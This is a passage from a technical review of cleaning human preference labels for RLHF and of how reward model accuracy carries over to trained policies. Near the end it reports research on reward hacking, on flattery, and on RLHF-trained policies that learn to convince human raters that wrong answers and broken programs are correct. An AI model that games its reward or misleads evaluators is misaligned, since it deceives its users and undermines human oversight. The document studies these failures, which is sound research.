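| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Complex prompts only | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
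| Varied prompts only | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Predictability of chosen response, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Predictability gap, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Predictability gap, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Most attempts at cleaning lowered the gold reward. It rose in 22 of the 52 cases: eight of 13 on HH-RLHF, six on PKU-SafeRLHF, five on HelpSteer2 and three on UltraFeedback. This count overstates the success of methods that remove or flip a fixed share of the pairs, because Yeh and Li tried four shares for each and reported the best. Removal after a majority vote is the only method that beat no cleaning on all four datasets.

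The results are also unstable. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that the whole committee voted against roughly halved the reward, to 3.27. Removing all pairs that a majority voted against, including those same pairs, raised it to 8.48. Label quality seems unlikely to explain both results. On HelpSteer2, removing the 10% of pairs with the smallest reward margins lowered the reward from 6.51 to 5.66, and removing 20% brought it back to 6.53.

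Swings this large make the 0.33 gain from majority voting on HelpSteer2 hard to distinguish from chance. The gains on HH-RLHF (1.29) and PKU-SafeRLHF (2.16) are more convincing, especially since they appeared again when Yeh and Li repeated the experiment with four other base models. On HelpSteer2, the same filter lowered the reward for three of those four models and left the fourth unchanged. On UltraFeedback, it made small differences, raising the reward for two models and lowering it for the other two.

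The choice of training algorithm mattered less. Majority-vote removal raised the reward in 26 of 28 cases across seven alternatives to DPO, including one noise-robust loss. One of the two exceptions was a large drop, from 6.92 to 4.31 on HelpSteer2.

Yeh and Li also had GPT-4o compare the responses of each model trained on cleaned data with those of the model trained on uncleaned data, using 200 prompts per dataset. They report how often the cleaned-data model won or tied. Cleaning looks much better by this measure. On UltraFeedback, every method scored at least 58%, although only three raised the gold reward. But because ties count as successes, two equally good models that tie on a fifth of the prompts would each score 60%.

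It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better preference labels. The Llama model imitates the chosen responses before it learns from the comparisons, so removing a pair with a bad chosen response also removes a bad example to imitate.

### Poor prompts behind suspect labels

Flipping did worse than removal in 16 of 20 direct comparisons, and it did better than leaving the data uncleaned in only three. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority vote had flagged and 50 that it had kept. The kept pairs mostly had clear instructions or specific questions. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for a list of product descriptions with no information about the products.

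Models tend to answer such prompts with generic or invented text. If both responses make up the products, a reward model can't learn much from either label, and flipping the label only rewards the other made-up response. Flipping also made the labels wrong on some flagged pairs that had been labeled correctly. Removing the flagged pairs avoids both problems.

The methods that select prompts support this explanation. On HH-RLHF, they kept less than 4% of the pairs without checking any labels, and raised the gold reward to 6.72 and 6.77, more than removing labels flagged using GPT-4o or reward margins did. A comparison with 6,000 randomly chosen prompts would show how much of the gain comes from better prompts and how much from training on less data.

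Yeh and Li's explanation for why the committee beat the single judge is less persuasive. They argue that when both responses are harmful, a single judge has about an even chance of agreeing with the label and keeping the pair, whereas the committee is more likely to remove the pair because its votes are mixed. But removal takes at least four of six votes. If each vote is effectively a coin flip, that happens 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than the single judge, which would remove about half.

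### When flipping works

Three other studies found that flipping labels helped. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Binghai Wang's team trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each seeing the pairs in a different order. About a quarter of the training pairs had a negative average margin, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected response above the chosen one. GPT-4 then labeled the validation pairs and agreed with the original label on 16% of the 500 pairs with the lowest margins, 54% of those with margins near zero and 96% of the 500 with the highest. If GPT-4 was right, a developer should flip the labels on the lowest-margin pairs and remove the pairs with margins near zero.

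The team also divided the training data into tenths by margin and trained a new reward model on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two were right about half the time. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths made that data useful for training.

Part of this result follows from how the team sorted the pairs. The lowest tenths consist of pairs whose labels contradict what ten reward models learned from the whole dataset. A model trained only on those pairs learns the opposite preferences and will do badly on any test set that resembles the rest of the data, even if the raters chose those labels sincerely.

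A better test is whether flipping helps a model that trains on all the data, and that result depended on which labels the team tested against. Reward models trained without flipping scored higher on the original human labels. Those trained with flipping were steadier on GPT-4's labels and on the pairs where GPT-4 and the human raters agreed. The team concluded that the models trained without flipping had overfitted to errors in the human labels. That may well be right, but the scores would look similar if flipping had moved the models towards GPT-4's preferences. The team also used GPT-4 to compare policies, and its judgments showed a clear improvement from flipping on harmful prompts and a smaller one on ordinary requests for help.

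Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a similar method at Microsoft. They trained a reward model on all the human labels, then flipped every label where the model scored the rejected response above the preferred one. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in OpenAI's summarisation data. They then used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on each version of the data, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each trained model's responses with those of the starting model.

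| Labels | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Flipped where the margin was negative | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With 4,000 test prompts per dataset, the first difference is too large to be due to chance in which prompts were chosen, but the second could be. Yeh and Li got the opposite result on HH-RLHF, where flipping by reward margin lowered the gold reward from 6.00 to 5.25. They flipped a fixed share of the pairs instead of stopping where the margin turned positive, and they used a different policy and evaluator, so it is unclear which change reversed the result.

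Xu and colleagues then treated the flipped labels as the human ground truth for the rest of their study. Their main result is that people need to label only 6% to 7% of the pairs to match a fully human-labeled dataset, but a reward model had changed a fifth to a quarter of the labels in the dataset they treated as fully human-labeled.

The strongest case for flipping comes from Skywork. After collecting the carefully checked human labels that produced its 3.2-point gain, the company automatically filtered tens of millions of public pairs using two of its own reward models. One was trained only on human-verified pairs, and the other on labels from language models given similar verified pairs as examples. The filter kept a label if the first reward model agreed with it and either the second reward model or a group of language-model judges did too.

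Liu and colleagues then asked people to check samples of the pairs that different reward models would keep and flip.

| Reward models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two earlier Skywork models together | 71% | 60% |
| Model trained on guided language-model labels | 78% | 79% |
| Model trained on human-verified labels | 84% | 88% |
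| Last two together | 86% | 92% |

By the arithmetic above, flipping the flagged pairs works about as well as deleting them with the earlier models, and clearly better with the last combination.

In an ablation on an early version of the data, a reward model trained on the original labels averaged 72.2 across several benchmarks after eight rounds of collection. Filtering without human guidance raised the average to 74.2, and flipping the rejected pairs and adding them back raised it only to 74.5. With human guidance, filtering raised the average to 79.0, and adding back the flipped pairs raised it to 83.0. People had directly verified some of the data in the guided version, so the filter doesn't account for the whole difference.

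### A scoring bug in UltraFeedback

It is usually debatable whether a flagged label is wrong, but UltraFeedback once contained errors that nobody disputes. GPT-4 had critiqued each response and given it an overall score. In 2023, Bartolome, Martin and Vila of the data company Argilla noticed that some responses with scathing critiques had scores of 10 out of 10. The dataset's creators found about 2,600 responses with that score and confirmed that many should have had a 1, an error that would make a bad response the preferred one in almost any preference pair.

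The Argilla team rebuilt the pairs using the average of GPT-4's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, which changed the chosen response for about half the prompts. They then used DPO to train a model, Notus, following the recipe for Zephyr, an earlier model trained on the faulty scores. Notus scored slightly higher than Zephyr on one chatbot test, AlpacaEval (91.4% vs. 90.6%), and slightly lower on another, MT-Bench (7.30 vs. 7.34).

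Replacing half the chosen responses therefore made almost no measurable difference. Many of the changes probably swapped one good response for another, and the faulty scores affected only about 1% of responses, too few to outweigh the rest of the data. The bug was still worth fixing, and finding it only required looking at the highest-scoring responses. Yeh and Li used Argilla's version of the dataset, so their uncleaned baseline already included this correction. That may be one reason further cleaning did so little for UltraFeedback.

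### Quora and StackExchange

The *WorldPM* experiments show how much the starting data matters. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba collected 800,000 pairs of answers from Quora and another 800,000 from StackExchange, and used readers' votes as the labels. They removed every pair in which a 72-billion-parameter Qwen reward model preferred the answer with fewer votes, then trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on the original data and on the filtered data.

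| Test set and source of its labels | Quora | Quora, filtered | StackExchange | StackExchange, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Human: votes by chatbot users | 60.2 | 62.2 | 62.8 | 63.5 |
| PPE Objective: verified answers | 57.7 | 62.9 | 62.1 | 64.1 |
| RMB: mainly GPT-4 | 66.1 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| RewardBench | 69.0 | 85.4 | 84.4 | 84.9 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 73.5 |

Filtering improved the Quora model on every test, by up to 16 points, and brought it roughly level with the StackExchange model. It helped the StackExchange model much less, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the site's stricter moderation. Filtering 2 million StackExchange pairs with two large reward models didn't help much more, changing scores by −0.2 to +2.3 points.

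The large gain on Quora doesn't prove that the filter found mistakes. If the votes there were coin flips, the filter would keep about half the pairs, all with labels that match the Qwen model's choices. A reward model trained on those pairs would learn Qwen's preferences and might do well on RewardBench, even though the votes contained no information. Removal with a single judge always has this effect, because the original labels only determine which pairs remain. Flipping the mismatched labels instead of removing those pairs gives every pair in the dataset the judge's label.

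Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on the StackExchange pairs that the filter had removed. The model trained on the most strongly rejected group scored 15.8% on RewardBench. Reversing all its choices would give a score of 84.2%, about as high as models trained on the kept pairs. The team interprets the removed labels as genuine preferences that conflict with the others, and argues against filtering them out. But the experiment doesn't show whether the labels are genuine preferences or mistakes. Every removed label is the opposite of Qwen's choice, whatever the voters' reasons, so a model trained on them will learn to reverse Qwen's choices.

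### Do the filter and the evaluator share tastes?

PrefCleanBench has this problem too, because it uses reward models both to select training data and to score the results. If reward models generally give higher scores to long answers or tidy formatting, filtering with some of them will raise the scores from others, whether or not people prefer those features.

Yeh and Li kept their gold reward model off the committee and rescored the policies with two more reward models. Majority-vote removal beat no cleaning in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was UltraFeedback, where one of the additional evaluators scored it slightly below the uncleaned baseline. These checks rule out a quirk of one evaluator as the explanation, but not a bias shared by reward models. One of the additional evaluators had the same developer and design as a committee member.

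They also compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human verdicts on 50 HH-RLHF prompts and reported a high Cohen's kappa without giving its value. The agreement is reassuring for one dataset and one cleaning method, but 50 prompts are too few to show how much improvement people would see.

The forum experiments offer a stronger test because the labels in their test sets come from different sources. The filtered Quora model gained 10.0 points on the set labeled mainly by GPT-4, 5.2 on verified answers and 2.0 on votes by chatbot users. The gain on verified answers is hard to explain by shared style preferences, since a solution's correctness doesn't depend on how reward models score its style. So the filter made the reward model more accurate on questions with right answers.

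The gain on human votes was small, but those votes are noisy, and even the much larger Qwen model that did the filtering scored only 63.7 on them. Filtering therefore closed more than half the gap between the Quora model and the Qwen model. Still, someone who saw only the 16-point gain on RewardBench would expect users to notice a much bigger difference than their votes suggest.

Skywork's human check addresses the objection most directly, and it shows that adding more reward models doesn't solve the problem. One of the earlier Skywork models agreed with people on 72% of kept labels and 61% of flipped ones. Combining it with the other earlier model gave 71% and 60%. Two reward models trained on much the same data make mostly the same mistakes, and the large improvement came only with models trained on carefully verified human labels. However, if the people who checked the samples followed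 the same guidelines as those who verified the training data, they would tend to approve a filter that had learned those guidelines. A check by ordinary users would be more independent.

### From model filters to human raters

None of these filters uses agreement between raters, so the success of majority-vote removal in PrefCleanBench is not evidence for removing human labels or raters that disagree with the majority. Some of the results don't concern human raters, since GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback and Skywork set aside all the originally human-labeled pairs before its second-stage filter.

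The pattern across datasets gives some support to quality controls during collection. Cleaning helped most on Quora, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, and Anthropic did not filter HH-RLHF's workers on agreement. It helped least on moderated StackExchange, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The 9,125 HelpSteer2 pairs in PrefCleanBench match what was left after NVIDIA kept the closest ratings and dropped the contested pairs, but before it removed ties. Perhaps NVIDIA's controls had already removed most of what an automatic filter would catch. But the datasets also differ in size, prompts and response quality, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the controls.

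If suspect labels often come from prompts that neither response could answer well, the cheapest control is to screen prompts before paying anyone to compare responses. Screening raters can't fix a pair in which both responses describe products that don't exist.

For the remaining pairs, a filter is more useful for choosing which labels to recheck than for deciding which are right. A developer could send 200 flagged pairs to raters who have search tools and can't see the original labels. Their answers would show what share of those labels are wrong, to within about seven percentage points. In most cases, that is precise enough to decide whether to keep, remove or flip the rest.

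## Whether reward model gains reach the trained policy

Most experiments on quality controls evaluate only the reward model. NVIDIA's filter added 1.4 points to a RewardBench score, but users talk to a policy, so their value depends on how closely the policy's behavior follows the reward model's accuracy. It follows fairly closely with best-of-N and much less closely with reinforcement learning.

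### Equal accuracy, different choices

Suppose a policy writes five responses to a prompt and two reward models score them.

| Response | True quality | Score from Model 1 | Score from Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Each model orders six of the ten pairs correctly, so both are 60% accurate. Both overrate E, the worst response, but only Model 1 ranks it first. Best-of-5 therefore returns E with Model 1 and A, the best response, with Model 2.

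The damage grows as the reward model chooses from more responses. If the policy writes only two of these responses, chosen at random, Model 1's picks have an average quality of 6.0, the same as random picks, and Model 2's average 6.6. With all five responses, Model 1 picks one with a quality of 2 and Model 2 picks one with a quality of 10.

### The same reward models in best-of-N and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested how well RewardBench 2 scores predict results in actual use. For best-of-N sampling, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model wrote 16 responses to each question from seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then picked the response it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average test result of its picks was 0.87.

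They also trained the same Tulu model with PPO, using 17 different reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training. (The best-of-16 column averages a different set of tasks, so its numbers aren't comparable with the PPO column.)

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu, with matching prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
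| Tulu, flipped labels | 42.0 | 56.4 | 49.8 |
| Tulu, flipped labels | 21.9 | 54.2 | 39.7 |
| Tulu, flipped labels | 6.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 |
| Two built from Tulu, with other prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |

The nine reward models that share the policy's starting model span 19 points on the benchmark, yet the policies trained with them finish within 1.2 points of one another. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, came from a different starting model than its policy and raised the policy's score by only 0.4 points. Malik and colleagues conclude that a developer should copy a good reward model's recipe instead of downloading the model.

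The results with flipped labels largely match what the 50% threshold predicts. A reward model that scored 42.0 still improved the policy, one that scored near the guessing level of 25 left it unchanged, and one that scored 6.1, having learned the preferences backwards, ruined it.

The flat result for the nine reward models may understate how much accuracy matters. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several settings for each reward model, which tends to shrink the differences between them. An average over nine benchmark tasks may also miss changes in tone or flattery that users would notice.

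Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran an experiment closer to the question of label quality. They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then used each reward model in turn as the gold reward model and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, and measured the share of the achievable gain that a policy kept when it followed a substitute.

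Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this outcome for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. These reward models differ only in their label errors, so the results are more relevant to quality control than comparisons of reward models that also differ in other ways. They suggest that cleaner labels tend to produce better policies. But accuracy explains only about 41% of the variation under PPO (0.64²), and policies with similarly accurate reward models often had very different outcomes.

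### Test pairs unlike the policy's responses

A benchmark measures a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of responses, usually from many models. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the policy's own responses, which change as the policy trains. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review, points out that good predictions on the original responses therefore don't guarantee that the policy will behave well after training.

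Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed how much the two kinds of accuracy can differ. They trained five reward models on labels from the same gold reward model, varying the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the policy. The reward model trained entirely on the policy's pairs was right 66.0% of the time on the policy's responses and 63.0% on responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. The one trained entirely on UltraFeedback pairs was right 58.7% and 76.2% of the time, respectively. Someone choosing between these two with a benchmark made of other models' responses would therefore pick the wrong one for training this policy.

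Matching the test responses to the policy does not fully solve the problem. When Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on responses from the model they were about to train, its rank correlation with PPO results rose only from 0.61 to 0.65, and its rank correlation with best-of-N results fell from 0.75 to 0.64.

### Policies that exploit a reward model's mistakes

If a reward model overrates some kind of response, reinforcement learning makes the policy produce more of it. This is called reward hacking, and an accuracy score is a poor predictor of it because one exploitable mistake may affect few test pairs.

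*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgment before choosing a response. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored within 0.6 points of each other on all three benchmarks. Rewards rose steadily when each was used to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. But the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

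The team suspected that RRM-32B often chose the right response for the wrong reason, such as choosing a sympathetic reply for its bullet points. A policy can add bullet points without becoming more sympathetic. Gemini 3 Pro checked the models' written reasons against reference explanations. On HelpSteer3, it rejected the reasons behind 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

Two reward models are too few to establish the cause, and Qwen3-14B had the advantage of being from the same model family as the policy. In a second, more persuasive experiment, Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B as a reward model in two ways, rewarding either any correct choice or only correct choices with sound reasons. The second method cut the share of correct choices with bad reasons from 47% to 29%, while accuracy rose by less than a point. Policies trained with the resulting reward models improved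 on several kinds of task.

The same problem can start with human labels, when raters choose the better response only because it is longer.

### Scores too close together to learn from

Policies don't always exploit the reward they are trained on. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a small policy trained on problems with known answers, and its average reward never exceeded its true accuracy across 25,600 responses. Even so, the improvement in the reward only partly carried over to the policy, because some groups of responses gave almost no usable signal under either the old reward or the new one.

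Razin and colleagues explain why this matters. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's average and lowers the rest. If all the likely responses score about the same, there is almost nothing to raise or lower, even when the reward model ranks them perfectly. For one prompt, the reward variance is

V = ½ × average of [r(y) − r(y′)]²

where y and y′ are two responses drawn from the policy. Their theorem concerns the time T that training needs to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount:

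T ≥ C × V^(−1/3)

Here V is averaged over the training prompts for the starting policy, and C depends on the size of the gain, the penalty for drifting, the length of responses and the network. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the minimum time. The proof shows that low variance makes the objective nearly flat at the start and keeps it from steepening quickly. High variance removes this obstacle but doesn't guarantee progress, since the reward model may give higher scores to the wrong responses.

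To test the theorem, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each of their five reward models. They added a sixth that kept the gold model's ranking but squeezed its scores together. For comparison, they also trained the policy directly on the gold scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale, because multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold without improving anything.

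| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained half on the policy's pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained on none of the policy's pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Gold ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the gold reward. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. With longer training, accuracy mattered more, and policies trained on imperfect rewards stopped improving sooner or got worse.

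Accuracy alone correlated negatively with the gain, but that result depends heavily on the squeezed model, which the team built to be accurate but unhelpful. It shows that accuracy is not sufficient, but not that accurate reward models are usually bad for training policies.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found a related problem with mediocre responses. In their simplest setting, training pushes each response up or down with strength

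probability of the response × (its score − the policy's average score)

Suppose the policy writes an excellent response (score 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (0.8) 20% of the time and bad ones (−1) otherwise. The average score is −0.62. The push towards each response is its probability times the difference between its score and the average, which is 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the excellent one. Training therefore moves the policy towards the mediocre response, where it can get stuck for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1, training would move the policy directly towards the excellent one.

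Some reward model errors help the policy, and others have no effect because they involve responses that the policy almost never generates or that already score below its average. Shang and colleagues designed a version of accuracy that discounts the errors least likely to do harm, then tested it with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. It usually predicted policy gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with those gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

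### Are moderately accurate reward models better?

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, to answer ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models judged relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied how long these reward models trained, which produced accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness.

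The best policies came from the middle of these ranges for all three qualities. Chen and colleagues attribute this to overfitting by the most accurate reward models. Reward variance may also play a part. The reward models that produced the best policies gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality.

This is weak evidence for aiming for moderate accuracy, and it doesn't justify leaving wrong labels in a dataset. Three other reward models scored the finished policies, and their accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9% were barely better than those of the best reward models used for training. Training time also varied along with accuracy, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one dataset, one family of policies and one reward model design.

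### Poor responses with correct labels

DPO has no separate reward model, so the quality of the training text matters more. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto et al., 2024) tested this using labels that were correct by construction, since they all came from a gold reward model.

For a high-quality dataset, a 160-million-parameter policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the best became the chosen response. For a low-quality dataset, it wrote only two, and the better one was chosen. DPO produced a clearly worse policy from a half-and-half mixture of the two datasets than from the high-quality data alone, while PPO with a reward model did about equally well on both.

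DPO raises the probability of the chosen text. If both responses are poor, a correct label still trains the policy to write the less poor one. A reward model can learn from the same pair which features are better. A policy trained with that reward model writes its own responses, which may be better than both responses in the pair.

The proposed remedy is to drop a pair whenever a reward model scores the policy's own new response above the chosen one. On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, with a mixture of original and model-written responses, this filtering raised the win rate over the starting model from 54% to 63%, as judged by GPT-4o. In a small blind test, people preferred responses from the model trained with filtering 66% of the time for helpfulness and 60% for harmlessness.

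A filter can therefore improve a DPO policy without removing any wrong labels, which is another reason not to credit PrefCleanBench's gains entirely to cleaner preferences.

### The value of one point

In a linear fit to the nine matching runs by Malik and colleagues, each extra point on the original RewardBench corresponds to about 0.3 points in best-of-16 and no gain in PPO. At that rate, NVIDIA's 1.4-point gain would add about 0.4 points in best-of-N. The best-of-N estimate depends heavily on one weak reward model, and NVIDIA's scores are above the range of these runs. Gains at NVIDIA's level may help even less, because *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and policy performance among top reward models.

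Reward model gains are more likely to reach the policy when the reward model starts out weak. In the same PPO runs, replacing a reward model that scored 42.0 on RewardBench 2 with one that scored 49.8 improved the policy by 3.8 points, but moving to one that scored 68.7 brought no further improvement. In Gao's experiments, additional label noise likewise hurt policies most when the error rate was already high. Quality controls are most likely to help users when the labels are bad enough to severely weaken the reward model.

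Label errors affect the policy more directly when the label itself determines the reward. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) examined training on mathematics problems, where the reward depends on matching an annotated answer. Training entirely on wrong answers lowered accuracy on a standard mathematics test by 9% compared with clean data. Earlier studies had reported that wrong answers did little harm, but their "wrong" data contained correct ones, which this study removed. The 9% figure doesn't apply to preference labels, because they pass through a reward model that averages over many of them.

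### Which label errors matter most

Overrating a bad response is usually worse than underrating a good one, because the policy can move towards the bad response, whereas it can often find another good one. But overrating a response does this harm only if the policy is likely to write it. Systematic label errors, such as a preference for flattery, lead the reward model to overrate a whole class of responses that any policy can easily produce. Random errors are spread over unrelated responses, so they give the policy no such pattern to follow. Disagreement filtering misses errors that raters share, so it may raise accuracy while leaving the errors that reinforcement learning amplifies.

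Filtering may also remove comparisons the reward model needs. Wen and colleagues found that PPO results depended most on how well the reward model separated the best responses from middling ones, while best-of-N depended more on how well it separated middling responses from poor ones. Razin and colleagues got higher reward variance and better accuracy on the policy's responses by training on pairs from that policy. But two responses from the same policy are often hard to tell apart, so a developer who drops contested pairs will probably lose many of these comparisons. Whether this loss outweighs the benefit of cleaner labels is untested, since Razin's labels came from a gold reward model and had no rater error.

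### An experiment from raw labels to policy

A direct test would start with raw votes and end with people comparing policies. Gooding and Mansoor came close, but they judged their policies by word overlap with reference summaries. With a budget of 30,000 labels, and supposing that raters are unanimous on 40% of pairs, the comparison could look like this:

| Training data | Pairs | Labels paid for |
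|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Three labels per pair, all kept | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Unanimous pairs only | 4,000 | 30,000 |
| Random pairs from the 10,000, all labels kept | 4,000 | 12,000 |

Comparing the unanimous pairs with the random 4,000 shows whether the filter selects better training data for the same number of pairs. Comparing the unanimous pairs with the 30,000 single labels shows whether the money was well spent. All the pairs should come from the same pool of prompts and responses, and every policy should train on the same prompts, including those on which raters disagreed.

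The reward models and policies should all start from the same model, and the rewards should be on a common scale. It would be best to compare policies at equal distances from the starting model as well as after equal training, because policies trained with more accurate reward models tend to reach a given true reward with less drift. Each version needs several training runs, with settings chosen on separate data. Running DPO alongside PPO would show how much of any gain comes from better text.

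The results should be judged by new raters who weren't screened for agreement with the old ones. Otherwise, the test will favor whatever standard the filter enforced. Reliably detecting a 52% win rate takes about 4,900 independent comparisons, while 55% takes about 800. Researchers should also measure factual errors, flattery and length, since an overall preference can hide a change in any of them.

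Testing the effect of removing whole raters requires data that links each label to a person. HelpSteer2 lacks those links, so *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) used the position of each rating instead. Another public dataset, MultiPref, identifies its raters.

The computing required is manageable. Malik and colleagues needed 64 GPU-hours per epoch for a reward model and 768 for a PPO run. Three runs of each version in the table would take about 10,000 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of what their project used.

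## Evidence that agreeing raters can be wrong

The earlier calculation of misleading pairs was based on the assumption that raters share some mistakes, which can't be removed by filtering out pairs that raters disagree on. Several studies have found these shared mistakes in real raters by comparing their judgements with an outside standard. The best-known studies are from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now old, but their raters were ordinary crowdworkers, students and freelancers, much like the people who still label preference data.

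### Confident answers hide factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound cautious in some responses and authoritative in others, and two further styles varied how complex the language was. Crowdworkers marked each response for errors, making about 7,200 annotations of 1,500 responses, and the most common answer became the label. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves, about 60 in each style. The table gives the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

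| Style | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' order is the reverse of the researchers'. Sixty responses are too few to show that the authoritative ones really contained more errors than the ordinary ones, but the gap between 2% and 25% is much too large to be chance. The researchers knew what they were testing for, and they acknowledge that their ratings weren't strictly unbiased.

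The crowdworkers seem to have paid attention. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of raters, the researchers included responses to the wrong prompt as an attention check, and raters scored these lower more than 97% of the time. The instructions also told raters to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. But the job paid £0.60 for a pair of responses, and median pay across the experiments was a little over £13 an hour. At that rate, a rater had less than three minutes to check two responses for seven kinds of error.

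Voting probably caused more errors to be missed. In the earlier experiment, agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a statistic that corrects for chance differently from kappa. A score of 0.64 requires individual raters to have flagged at least 13% of the responses, yet the votes flagged about 6%. So other raters often outvoted the person who reported an error. Some of those reports were surely mistaken, but many were probably right, judging by the researchers' own count.

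### Convincing answers that are still wrong

A policy can learn to exploit what raters miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known answers. (This is a different team from the Wen and colleagues who compared reward model accuracy with policy results.)

On the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Three to five readers with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. On the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They could run it on their own test cases, and the correct verdict was based on an average of 34 test cases per problem. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

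The team trained a 7-billion-parameter policy for each task with PPO. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and another trained on votes by chatbot users. For 250 questions per task, raters then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in answers that raters approved | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
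|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The policies' answers were hardly more correct after training, so most of the extra approval did not come from better accuracy. With the first reward model, raters' overall error rate on the reading task rose from 42.9% to 58.5%. That is worse than guessing, so Condorcet's condition does not hold there.

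Error rates rose for 71% to 76% of the individual raters on the reading task and for 90% on the programming task, so the problem was not limited to a few gullible raters whom a developer could screen out. On the programming task, raters spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so a drop in effort does not explain the errors either.

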